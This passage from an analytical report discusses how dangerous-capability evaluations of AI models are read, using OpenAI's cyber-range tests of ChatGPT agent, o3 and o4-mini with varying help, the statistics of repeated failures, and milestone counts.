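The two sides disagree less if they separate small responses from disruptive ones. Under the cost rule, a verified success on a dangerous task easily justifies more attempts, a review of where the failed runs went wrong, and early work on safeguards. Restricting millions of users or halting a training run requires stronger evidence, such as a success rate near the one the table lists for the time until the next check.

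### Partial progress and success with help

Some signals can appear before a model completes a dangerous task even once. When OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT agent, it tested models on two simulated networks, giving them only the goal, the goal and a rough plan, or part of the code for a solution. No model succeeded with the goal alone or with the plan, but o3, o4-mini and ChatGPT agent all succeeded on both networks with high accuracy when they had the code. About seven months later, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time.

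That looks like a useful early warning, but success with partial code may show only that a model can finish someone else's solution. All three models passed, so the test could not show which was closest to succeeding alone. The failures without help were also weak evidence, because each model had 30 attempts under each condition on the larger network, and 30 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 12 percent. Højmark and colleagues also found that measures of how much help a model needs can badly underestimate its unaided success rate.

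OpenAI also counted the intermediate milestones that each model reached. On the larger network, the models found the first servers but rarely got further, which fits the company's view that they were still below High. But OpenAI's software could detect only some milestones, and the company left out necessary ones that were hard to measure. Even with a complete count, an average does not show whether every run stopped at the same step, a problem that also applies to AISI's range The Last Ones.
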